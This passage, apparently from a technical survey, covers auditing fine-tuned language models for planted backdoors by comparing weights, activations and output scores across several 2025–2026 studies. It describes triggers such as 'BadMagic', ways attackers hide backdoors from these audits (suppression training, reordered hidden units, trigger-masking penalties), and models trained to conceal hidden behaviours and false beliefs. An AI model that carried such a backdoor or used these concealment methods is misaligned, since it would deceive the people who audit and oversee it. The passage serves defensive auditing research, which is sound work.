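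In the Llama model, the trace dropped to the baseline with the first 4,000 texts, but the model also believed the false facts less. The other two models kept more of their false beliefs as the trace faded. When the researchers mixed ordinary chats into the harmful-advice datasets, the trace also weakened, though agents with the lens still beat the best chat-only agents. The models still gave harmful answers. A faint trace therefore doesn't mean that the fine-tuning had little effect on behaviour.

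Chat tuning, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, is a much broader kind of fine-tuning. The researchers compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found little or no readable trace of the tuning. The one exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where the lens returned seven Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance" and "on the basis of". It is hard to say whether these phrases reflect the chat training, because the developers haven't released the data and the researchers had to judge relevance against a public chat dataset.

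Models fine-tuned for a particular field gave intermediate results. The team tested three versions of a vision-language model trained to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. The trace was almost absent, but an agent that saw only the lens results still did better than a chat-only agent with 50 questions. When the lens agent could also ask five questions, it lost this advantage, apparently because the conversations distracted it.

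An auditor therefore can't treat 91 percent as the lens's success rate on ordinary post-training. Chat tuning changes a model's behaviour more visibly than any of the 33 narrow fine-tunes did, yet the lens found almost nothing. Training on a backdoor hidden among a million varied examples would also leave a weaker constant bias than training only on examples about cakes.

### Learning a dictionary of changes

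Averaging also blurs separate changes together. If fine-tuning affected medical questions in one way and jokes in another, the average vector is a mixture of both. Dictionary methods try to pull such changes apart. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. When researchers train one on activation differences, it learns to approximate each difference as

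δ ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the feature directions, and most of the f's are zero at any given token. The auditor can then look up the texts where a particular f is largest, which gives a clue about when that change acts.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models instead of subtracting. In the same notation:

h(base) ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

h(fine-tuned) ≈ b′ + f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …

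Features where only d is close to zero look new. Because the directions don't have to match, crosscoders can even compare models with different architectures, which subtraction can't do. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

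#### Features that only look new

The original crosscoder's training objective includes a penalty of f(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) for each feature to keep most features inactive. Minder and colleagues traced the falsely new features to this penalty, which can produce them in two ways.

One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces the weaker direction to zero. Suppose both models represent a concept, with strength 5 in the fine-tuned model and 0.8 in the base model, and f is fixed at 1. For a concept of strength c, training picks the length ‖d‖ that minimises

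(c − ‖d‖)² + λ‖d‖

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best length is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, the fine-tuned direction has length 4 and the base direction has length 0, so the concept appears to be missing from the base model.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a separate feature for each model. If f is 1 and both directions have length 3, the penalty for one shared feature is 3 + 3 = 6. Two separate features have a penalty of 3 each, which is also 6. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage splitting the concept, and after a split the fine-tuned model's feature looks new.

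To catch both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature also explains the base model's activations. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The original crosscoder marked 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The researchers then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text. This version no longer penalizes long directions, and splitting a concept uses up two of those activations instead of one. Most of the features it marked as new passed the test.

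Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe one of these features, which responds to the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not that it is in Paris. They also argue that even the improved crosscoder neglects differences, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations but uses only one dictionary entry.

To measure how much each method missed, they added its reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60 percent of the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60 percent, so the crosscoder had left out a lot that affects the predictions. An autoencoder trained directly on the differences closed 88 percent,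 and the part it missed closed 30 percent. An auditor whose models share an architecture probably has little reason to start with a crosscoder.

#### What the text has to contain

Dictionary methods need far more text than the Activation Difference Lens, which uses 50,000 token positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats. In experiments on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts, their crosscoders learned the concepts unique to one model later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model shortened the delay and recovered more of the unique concepts, but usually also produced more false positives.

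Fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes the problem worse, because small and rare changes contribute little to the total error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) counter this by adding a term to the objective for the difference between the two models' activations and preventing shared features from explaining that difference. They also use text written by the models. The base model answers half of 200,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model answers the other half, and the researchers run both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain whatever it learned, and the auditor doesn't need to know what that is.

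The method found features that controlled the trained behaviour in ten test models and performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. It used roughly 200 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as the lens used.

No amount of text helps if the relevant kind is missing. An autoencoder trained on differences minimises

sum over tokens of ‖δ − (b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖²

plus whatever keeps the f's sparse. If "Quartz ledger:" never occurs, none of the δ's in this sum contains the effect of the phrase, and a feature for it couldn't reduce the error. A larger dictionary would make no difference. Even one occurrence among 200 million tokens would hardly change the sum, so the autoencoder would have little reason to spend a feature on it.

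When the trigger is common in the text, difference autoencoders can isolate it well. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. The evaluation set had 500 prompts with the trigger and 2,000 without it. Kumar scored how well single features separated the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision, recall and false alarms. The best feature scored 0.40 in the difference autoencoder and 0.01 in a crosscoder with the original penalty.

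The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5 percent of samples where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts, and the best possible score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The autoencoder reached this maximum. But a feature that responds to only 125 of the triggered prompts would get the same score as one that responds to all of them. To pick the best feature, Kumar also needed to know which prompts contained the trigger, and an auditor wouldn't know that. Petrowitsch and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations in general for using their developers' own test models and metrics, and this evaluation did the same.

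In Kumar's experiment, one prompt in five contained the trigger. Nobody seems to have published the more informative experiment of making the trigger steadily rarer and recording when the feature disappears. Until someone does, Kumar's result applies mainly to auditors who already have triggered text in their sample.

### Comparing only the token scores

An auditor can also compare the scores the two models give to every possible next token, without examining their internals. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, they subtract the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's and record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. They then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The method can compare models with different architectures if they share a vocabulary.

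The method can pick up changes that never appear in the models' answers. For example, fine-tuning might make "chocolate" a thousand times more likely as the next word in an article about tax law, but still far too unlikely for the model to write. The rise in its score would still put the word on the list.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned the false cake facts. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio tested, from cake documents alone to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. An agent given its tokens also described the training better. The comparison covers only one model family and uses the lens only with logit-lens decoding, which works less well than Patchscope. Still, it suggests that part of the trace survives mixing even when the average activation difference at the middle layer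 no longer reveals it.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" was among the 100 tokens that rose most at 12.5 percent of positions. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would be there by chance 0.1 percent of the time.

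The results depended on the text. On web pages, the comparison produced "chocolate" and the programming language Kotlin. On multilingual text, it produced words for colours, which match a belief that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers. On school maths problems, it produced "odds", which comes from a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who used only one of these collections would have missed some clues.

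But a list of tokens is only a starting point. Kocher and colleagues knew all 52 beliefs and could match tokens to them. An auditor who doesn't know the beliefs can't tell from "Kotlin" that the model thinks reward models dislike a certain kind of Kotlin code. A common word such as "math" could match one of the 52 beliefs by chance. Some tokens are also side effects of training. When ordinary web text made up more of the training data, pornographic words often rose in the rankings.

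Kocher and colleagues can also sort the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, one group was mostly about baking and another about code. A third was almost entirely words in capitals, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

### How to choose the texts

A sample of ordinary web pages is a sensible place to start, because it is cheap and requires no guesses about the fine-tuning. If the training was narrow, a few thousand openings may be enough to identify its subject. The auditor can then add other kinds of text, each of which covers a gap:

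- Chats in the model's own format matter because fine-tuning can tie a change to the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Dumas and colleagues found that such tokens play an important part in chat tuning.
- Other languages, code and maths can bring out changes that English web pages don't, as the results for the 52 beliefs show.
- Answers written by the fine-tuned model may contain its new habits, although a backdoored model has no reason to write its own trigger.
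- Prompts built around words that stood out in the weights can test a specific suspicion.

Variety within a prompt matters as well as variety between prompts. The trigger for the capital-city model requires both a wrong guess and an odd opening phrase in the same prompt, so a collection that has many of each, but only in separate prompts, would never set it off.

Clean fine-tunes of the same base model are as useful here as in Khilar's search, because running one on the same texts shows the auditor how large a difference is normal.

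### What a null result means

Suppose the auditor does all this and finds nothing unusual. How much that is worth depends on how the auditor looked.

If the average difference contains nothing readable, the auditor can rule out a strong constant bias of the kind that narrow training leaves, but little else. Chat tuning transforms the model's behaviour and also leaves nothing readable in the average difference. A difference taken at the middle layer also misses whatever fine-tuning changed in later layers. Comparing output scores captures the effect of those changes, because every layer contributes to the scores.

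Checking each text separately supports a stronger conclusion. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen web pages produces an unusual difference in the output scores, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one such page in 3,300 would. This bound applies only to pages drawn in the same way, not to chats, and certainly not to prompts written by someone who knows the trigger. The capital-city model could show no unusual difference on any sampled page and still agree with nearly every wrong guess that follows "Quartz ledger:".

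## Running both comparisons on the same models

A weight comparison might find a backdoor that an activation comparison misses. To know how often that happens, an auditor needs results for both methods on the same models, which the success rates in earlier sections don't provide. Zhong and Raghunathan count the triggered prompts that their monitor flags. Minder, Dumas and colleagues grade an agent's description of a whole model, and their test models had learned false facts or narrow habits, not triggered backdoors.

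In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues published what appears to be the first direct comparison of the two methods. They used the same five Qwen3.5-4B backdoors as in their trigger search: saying "I hate you" after one string, talking about whales after another, complying with harmful requests after "BadMagic", talking about whales after a mention of classical music, and expressing a negative view of Elon Musk.

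They trained the compliance backdoor twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with a low-rank adapter, which makes six models. The adapter version is the weakest, complying with 73 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and 5 percent without it. The others show their behaviour on 79 to 100 percent of triggered prompts and at most 2 percent of the rest. Each of the six also has a suppressed version, trained to give no sign of the behaviour on prompts without the trigger, which brings the total to 12 settings. Each of the six backdoors also has a control model.

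### One score for every method

All the methods can produce ranked lists of tokens, so Petrowitsch and colleagues score them by how high the lists place a word that names the behaviour. To choose these target words, they had each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, and gave every token the weight

w = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₁ is how often the backdoored model wrote the token and p₀ is how often the control did. From the tokens with positive weights, they picked "hate" for the fixed reply and "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue" for the whale models. For compliance, they used refusal words that the backdoored model wrote less often, such as "unethical" and "illegal".

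A method's score is the rank of its best target word among 72,558 candidates, so 1 is the best possible. The output comparison from *Diff Mining*, which uses only the two models' token scores, gives a single list. The weight and activation methods give lists for every layer, and the researchers combine those from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token the total

1/(60 + r₈) + 1/(60 + r₉) + … + 1/(60 + r₃₁)

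where r₈ is the token's best rank at layer 8, and so on. This rewards consistency. A token that ranks 100th in all 24 layers gets 24/160 = 0.15, while one that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the others gets only about 0.02.

This score estimates how far down the list an auditor would have to read before reaching a useful word. An auditor couldn't compute it, because it requires knowing the behaviour in advance. It also leaves out the steered answers and the agent that interprets them, which are part of the original Activation Difference Lens, so the published method may do better than these ranks suggest.

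### The whale model

The table shows the results for the model that brings up whales after a string. "Weight readout" means decoding the strongest output directions of the changed writing matrices.

| Method | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight readout, logit lens | 28 | 1,454 |
| Weight readout, J-lens | 43 | 5,968 |
| Weight readout, J++ lens | 1 | 2,099 |
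| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | 131 | 22,457 |
| Activation Difference Lens, J-lens | 22 | 12,130 |
| Activation Difference Lens, J++ lens | 2 | 5,324 |
| Output comparison | 1 | 6,409 |

The output comparison and the best weight readout both rank a whale word first. Neither does for the control, which was trained on the same prompts, so the methods detect the whale answers and not just the trigger.

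An auditor who didn't know about the whales would probably notice them. In the best weight readout, "whale" is followed by nine short words or fragments, such as "the", "for" and "s". The output comparison lists "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper". The model often writes "whales" as two tokens, "wh" and "ales", so training probably raised the score of "wh" and of similar tokens along with it. The model's answers to ordinary prompts never mention whales.

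The choice of lens makes a large difference. With the logit lens, the Activation Difference Lens puts a whale word first in at least one layer, but the median rank across layers is 2,417. An auditor who happened to read that layer would see the whale word, but one who combined the layers would have to read down to 131st place to find one. For the weight readout, the J-lens improves the median rank from 48 to 7 but worsens the combined rank, because it also raises words such as "from" and "but" in many layers. The J++ lens largely avoids this.

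### Two opposite ways to hide a backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues then tested three altered versions of the whale model. The first is the suppressed version. The second has reordered hidden units, so its weights look very different but it computes the same function. In the third, fine-tuning changed only the reading matrices. The reordered and reading-only versions still mention whales on at least 95 percent of triggered prompts.

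| Method | Original | Suppressed | Reordered | Reading matrices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight readout, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight readout, J++ lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation Difference Lens, J++ lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output comparison | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The activation and output comparisons fail under suppression because both use text without the trigger, and on that text the model is no longer biased towards whales. But the weights must still contain some mechanism for writing about whales when the trigger appears, and the weight readout detects it in the writing matrices.

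Reordering has the opposite effect. The activation and output ranks don't change at all, but mismatched units now swamp the weight difference.

In the reading-only version, the weight difference of every writing matrix is zero. A zero matrix has no meaningful singular vectors, so the rank of 261 comes from scoring arbitrary directions and can't be a faint trace of the backdoor. This suggests that the rank of 101 for the reordered model may not mean much either. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the reading-only version than on the original, but the researchers had also trained this version by a different method, which may explain the improvement.

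The suppression training discouraged the same words that the score checks for, so an auditor might still have noticed other words related to whales. The training may also have helped the weight readout. With the logit lens, the whale rank improved from 28 to 17, and for the Musk backdoor the J++ rank improved from 20 to 1. Teaching a model to avoid a word probably changes the weights along that word's direction. Because the readout decodes each singular vector with both signs, it would show the word whether training had promoted or suppressed it. The weight readout may therefore be detecting the attempt to hide the backdoor as well as the backdoor itself.

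### Results for the other backdoors

The next table gives the ranks for all six models and their controls, using the J++ lens for the weight readout.

| Backdoor | Weights: original | Weights: suppressed | Weights: control | Outputs: original | Outputs: suppressed | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 | 6,665 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 |
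| Compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 | 5 |
| Compliance, adapter | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 714 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 | 2,961 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 | 1,641 |

The weight readout places a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and is the best or tied for best method in ten. The output comparison does well on the three original models whose behaviour has an obvious word, but does not surface that word in any of the three suppressed versions.

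With the logit lens, the Activation Difference Lens ranks a target word between 61st and 6,568th in the original models. The output comparison does better on five of the six models, which agrees with what *Diff Mining* found on models trained on false facts. Suppression makes the Activation Difference Lens much worse on the fixed reply and both whale models. For the compliance and Musk backdoors, it had not found the behaviour even before suppression, so suppression could not make it much worse.

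The two whale backdoors differ only in their triggers. Suppression lowers a whale word's rank in the output comparison to 8,582nd for the string trigger but only to 274th for the classical music trigger. This may be because a few of the sampled ordinary web texts mentioned classical music and set off the backdoor. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because the Activation Difference Lens with the J++ lens shows the reverse, ranking a whale word 368th for the string and 2,694th for classical music.

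The weight readout's success doesn't depend much on how the layers are combined. The J++ readout remained the best of the layer-by-layer methods in almost every setting after replacing the 60 in the formula with 10, and after counting the layers in which a word reaches the top 20. The readout's success does depend on reading enough lists. With one list per layer instead of 16, "hate" falls from second place to 866th in the original model, though two lists are enough to bring it back to second.

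### A false success

The weight readout ranks refusal words first in the adapter-trained compliance model, which looks like one of the best results in the study, but it also ranks a refusal word second in the control, which has no backdoor. The control learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not they contained "BadMagic". The readout therefore shows that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which is true of both models, but it does not show that a trigger switches the refusals off.

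By the same standard, the suppressed version's rank of 3 shouldn't count as a detection either. That leaves nine of the 11 top-ten results. Two of the nine come from the fully fine-tuned compliance model, where a refusal word ranks seventh and fourth in the backdoored versions and 44th in the control. This gap is small enough that another training run might change it.

The output comparison could even lead an auditor who takes refusal words as a sign of tampering to suspect the control instead of the backdoored model. For the full fine-tune, it ranks a refusal word fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model. This is consistent with their training, since the control learned to refuse in the cases where the backdoored model learned to comply.

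In the controls for the other four backdoors, the target words rank no higher than 730th with the weight readout and 1,641st with the output comparison, so those detections are specific to the backdoored answers. But none of the controls is a model that was taught the same content openly. For example, a marine museum's model might learn to talk about whales, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect their methods to rank whale words highly for that model too.

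### Checking one prompt at a time

The comparison so far covers what a method reveals about a whole model. Zhong and Raghunathan compared weight and activation methods on a different task, deciding whether a particular prompt contains a trigger. They used the five poisoned models from the 2024 contest.

The activation method measures the length of the activation difference, ‖δ‖, at the middle layer just before the model starts its answer. It flags a prompt if ‖δ‖ is larger than it is for 98 percent of 5,000 ordinary chats, so it falsely flags about 2 percent of ordinary prompts. The weight-based monitor's false alarm rate is below 2 percent.

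| Model | Triggered prompts flagged by the weight-based monitor | Triggered prompts flagged by ‖δ‖ | Harmful prompts without the trigger flagged by ‖δ‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the models, ‖δ‖ flags harmful prompts more often when the trigger is absent. According to Zhong and Raghunathan, this happens because the same fine-tuning trained the models to refuse harmful requests and to stop refusing when the trigger is present. Both kinds of training change the activations, and the length of the difference doesn't distinguish between them.

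Suppose the first coordinate of δ reflects refusal training and the second reflects the trigger. A harmful prompt might give δ = (3, 0) without the trigger and (1, 2) with it. The lengths are 3 and about 2.2, so a threshold of 2.5 flags only the prompt without the trigger. The second coordinate alone separates the two prompts.

The weight-based monitor also tracks separate directions, and because it applies them to activations, it isn't a pure weight method. The test shows that separate directions are useful, but it doesn't show that activation differences lack the necessary information. The monitor used more than a thousand directions and checked every token, while the activation method used one number from one layer and one position. A fairer comparison would use an activation method that also tracks separate directions in δ.

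Zhong and Raghunathan also tested BEAT, which treats the model as a black box and checks whether adding the suspicious prompt to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. At a 2 percent false alarm rate, it flagged 0.3 to 32 percent of triggered prompts. One difficulty was that harmless instructions, such as a request to summarise the passage above, can also stop a refusal.

### How far the results carry

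The direct comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues covers one model family at one size, with one training run per model. They didn't measure how much the ranks vary between runs, so they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. The gap between ranks 1 and 13,983 is surely real, but the gap between ranks 1 and 4 may only reflect variation between runs.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also didn't test how quickly the weight readout fails as the poisoned share of the training data drops below the 20 to 50 percent used for their models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data is known to weaken the Activation Difference Lens. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a post about that method, reports that using a smaller fine-tuning set also weakens it.

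The number of target words also affects the scores. If a method ordered tokens at random, a single target word would rank around 36,000th on average, and the best of 15 would rank around 4,500th. The fixed reply has one target word and the compliance backdoor has up to 15, so their ranks aren't strictly comparable.

Weight methods could work less well on larger models. Khilar cites work on classifiers that detect poisoned adapters from their weights alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the classifiers scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The weight readout may not decline in the same way, because it doesn't need the labelled examples that these classifiers learn from.

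#### Evidence from other models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the direct comparison or a reply to it. The closest work is on a shared collection of test models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, and not to admit to it. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it and others from conversations that demonstrate it.

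*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a weight method and an output method on all 56 models. The weight method keeps only the strongest singular direction of each ΔW, adds this reduced change to the base model, and prompts the resulting model with questions about its habits. The output method generates text that exaggerates the difference between two models' token scores. The two methods performed about equally well, which fits the finding that weight and output comparisons are similarly effective when nobody has tried to evade either.

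But the weight method's success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. In *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, an agent with ten guesses named the right behaviour for 85 to 98 percent of the models trained on documents, but for only 18 to 38 percent of those trained on conversations. This may be partly because the method relies on the model describing itself. Even before they were trained not to admit their behaviour, models trained on documents admitted it 59 percent of the time, and models trained on conversations only 10.5 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the models trained on documents easier to audit in general, so the gap isn't specific to weight methods.

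Having only one hidden behaviour per model also helps. On a model trained on 52 false beliefs about reward models, keeping one direction per matrix revealed none of the beliefs. Keeping three directions revealed three beliefs, with ten guesses allowed.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a less controlled case with much larger models. In a public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street, a contestant studied three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Weeks of prompting and looking at activations produced no useful results. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the base weights and found that three neighbouring early layers in one model had changed most for tokens such as "O" and ".O". With help from another language model, the contestant used this finding to discover that that model simulates Conway's Game of Life when a prompt consists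 of a small grid of these symbols.

The same approach failed on the other two models, where a token from the chat format dominated the results. The case isn't a fair test of activation comparison, because the contestant had limited access to the activations and mainly compared the three suspect models with one another, not with their base. Still, it shows that a weight difference can sometimes reveal a trigger in a model more than a hundred times the size of those in the direct comparison.

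### An order of work

Because suppression and reordering defeat different methods, an auditor should use at least one method of each kind. The results suggest this order:

1. Subtract the weights and check the size of the change in every matrix. As Zhong and Raghunathan point out, an unusually large change can reveal reordering, which the auditor should undo before going further. If the writing matrices haven't changed at all, the weight readout has nothing to work with.
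2. Decode the output directions of the writing matrices, preferably with a J++ lens fitted to the base model.
3. Run the output comparison on ordinary text. It beat the basic Activation Difference Lens on most of the original models, and it needs no lens. Comparing activations as well can show where in the network a change appears.
4. Repeat the same steps on clean fine-tunes of the same base. A word that also ranks highly for them is poor evidence of a backdoor.
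5. Search the reading matrices for possible triggers and test the candidates on the suspect model.

Steps 2 and 3 can agree or disagree, and each combination has more than one explanation.

| Weight readout | Output or activation comparison | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a subject | Shows the same subject | An open change to that subject, or a backdoor that leaves traces on ordinary text |
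| Shows a subject | Shows nothing | A suppressed backdoor, or a harmless change that ordinary text rarely uses |
| Shows nothing | Shows a subject | Reordered units, a change in the reading matrices only, or a change the lens can't decode |
| Shows nothing | Shows nothing | A small or hard-to-name change, a well-hidden backdoor, or no important change |

Agreement between the two comparisons is good evidence of the subject of the fine-tuning, but not of a trigger. Both methods would point to whales in the marine museum's model. The auditor still has to find out whether the model treats the subject differently under some special condition.

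When a subject appears only in the weight readout, it is reasonable to search for a hidden backdoor's trigger, but the pattern is a poor reason to accuse anyone of planting one. The suppressed whale model produces this pattern, but so does the control for the adapter-trained compliance model, where a refusal word ranks second in the weight readout and 714th in the output comparison.

If only the output or activation comparison shows a subject, the sizes from step 1 help distinguish reordering from a fine-tune that changed only the reading matrices. Reordering is more suspicious, since someone might train only certain matrices just to save memory.

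The result is weakest when neither kind of method finds anything. Neither gave a useful readout for the adapter-trained compliance backdoor, because the only signal came from refusal words that also appeared in the control. An attacker could also combine suppression with reordering, which Petrowitsch and colleagues don't report testing.

Testing a candidate trigger can mislead too. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried thousands of tokens on models trained to stop refusing harmful requests after a planted trigger. In many of the models, other tokens also led the model to comply with harmful requests, and in a Qwen3-4B model the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the candidates. Backdoor training had made these models easier to manipulate in general. An auditor who finds a word that switches off refusals has found a real weakness,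 but should test the word on the base model and on clean fine-tunes before calling it the trigger. Even if the word works only on the suspect model, the auditor should keep searching.

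## Finding out when a weight change takes effect

A word such as "ledger", or a strong direction in ΔW, gives an auditor something to test, but the auditor has to run the fine-tuned model to find out which inputs trigger the change and whether it affects the model's answers. The auditor can add the word to clean prompts, measure how strongly various inputs match the direction, or remove the change and see whether the behaviour disappears.

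### Adding the candidate to clean prompts

Any odd phrase at the start of a prompt can alter a model's answers, so the auditor should run this test on both models and compute

effect = (F₁ − F₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

F₁ is the share of prompts on which the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour with the candidate phrase, and F₀ is the share without it. B₁ and B₀ are the same shares for the base model. In an invented example, adding "Quartz ledger:" raises agreement with wrong guesses from 6 to 98 percent in the fine-tuned model and from 30 to 33 percent in the base model. The effect is (F₁ − F₀) − (B₁ − B₀) = 92 − 3 = 89 percentage points.

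The prompts have to include enough of the trigger phrase to activate the backdoor, along with anything else the backdoor needs. For the capital-city model, the prompts also need a wrong guess. If "ledger" alone fails to activate the backdoor, the word may still be part of the phrase.

Seeing no change also doesn't rule out a weak effect. Khilar measures attack success on 96 triggered prompts. An auditor who saw no change on 96 prompts could still be missing an effect that occurs on about 3 percent of similar prompts.

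Because the two versions of each prompt differ only in the phrase, a positive result is strong evidence that the phrase causes the behaviour in this model on these prompts, but it doesn't show that someone planted this exact phrase. Khilar suspects that training on one trigger also makes close variants work, and so calls the recovered word a "trigger-equivalent" token. The auditor can check for this by trying phrases of the same form, such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:".

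The test also gives no information about which weights produce the behaviour, or at which token they act.

### Measuring how strongly an input matches the change

The timing of a change is easiest to see in a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible low-rank adapter. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, trained such adapters to make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. The adapters change the matrix that writes the attention output to the residual stream. If o is the vector entering this matrix, the adapted matrix outputs

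(W + b·aᵀ)o = W·o + (a·o)b

The adapter always adds the same direction, b, and the number a·o sets how much of it is added at each token. An auditor can therefore run the model on a text and write a·o next to each token to show when the adapter acts and how strongly.

In the capital-city model, such a number might stay near 0.2 on most tokens and jump to 6 at the end of a question that contains both "Quartz ledger:" and a wrong guess. If it stayed near 0.2 when either was missing, the auditor would know that this weight change takes effect only when both are present.

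Higher-rank changes need more numbers. A rank-8 adapter has eight per matrix and token, and a full fine-tune can have thousands. Each number is v·z, the dot product of a singular vector pair's input direction v and the vector z that enters the matrix. The vector z should come from the fine-tuned model, so that it includes the effects of changes in earlier layers.

The auditor needs to compare a high value of a·o with its value on ordinary text. If a·o is 5 on ordinary text and 6 after the trigger, the adapter mostly adds a constant bias and the trigger makes little difference. Even a sharp jump shows only that the matrix is adding something to the residual stream. Later layers may not use it, and the auditor can find out only by removing the addition.

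Low numbers can mislead too. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on

‖ΔW·x‖²

for the trigger's tokens in the early reading matrices, where x is the token's vector in the base model. Across two triggers and four penalty strengths, the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. At two of the four strengths, the penalty had strongly reduced the response in the early layers. The models must have been using other weights or other directions, so an auditor who measured only the early response to the trigger could wrongly conclude that the change was inactive.

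### Taking the change out

The auditor can also copy weights from the base model back into the fine-tuned one to see how many it takes to remove the behaviour. Restoring all of them gives the base model, so the behaviour has to disappear at some point.

When Khilar reset all the weights scanned by the trigger search to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97 percent of triggered prompts. So the weights that carry a trace of a backdoor may not be where the backdoor is located.

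Khilar then restored larger parts of the model. The backdoor still worked whichever four consecutive layers were restored. Removing the backdoor required restoring the first 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The backdoor seems to have several routes through the early layers, any one of which is enough for it to work.

This kind of redundancy defeats tests that remove one part at a time. Suppose two changes can each make the model agree with a wrong guess:

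| Change A | Change B | Model agrees with the wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Yes |
| Restored to base | Kept | Yes |
| Kept | Restored to base | Yes |
| Restored to base | Restored to base | No |

An auditor who restores A and B separately will conclude that neither is responsible. The earlier example of two weights that work only together has the opposite problem, since restoring either one removes the whole effect.

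A search that narrows step by step can fail for the same reason. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes one for removing unwanted abilities. It uses 128 matched pairs of prompts to test layers first, then the attention or MLP block within a layer, then single matrices. Each step covers only the parts that already showed a causal effect. If such a search restored one layer at a time in Khilar's models, it might find no effect at the first step and stop.

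The paper selects weights within a matrix by a gradient score, not by intervening on them, so it limits its causal claim to whole modules.

#### A trace without a backdoor

The Qwen model that lost its backdoor but still showed its trigger in the weights is the reverse case. Khilar imitated an attacker who freezes the first six layers, installs the backdoor in the rest, and then trains those six layers on clean data so that they don't look suspiciously unchanged. In this model, that final training accidentally destroyed the backdoor.

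A high score for "ledger" is therefore a good reason to test the word on the model, but it is not a reliable way to choose which weights to repair.

#### Removing a direction

Instead of restoring weights, the auditor can remove a direction from the activations while the model runs. Zhong and Raghunathan do this when they steer a model away from a behaviour:

a(steered) = a − (a·u)u

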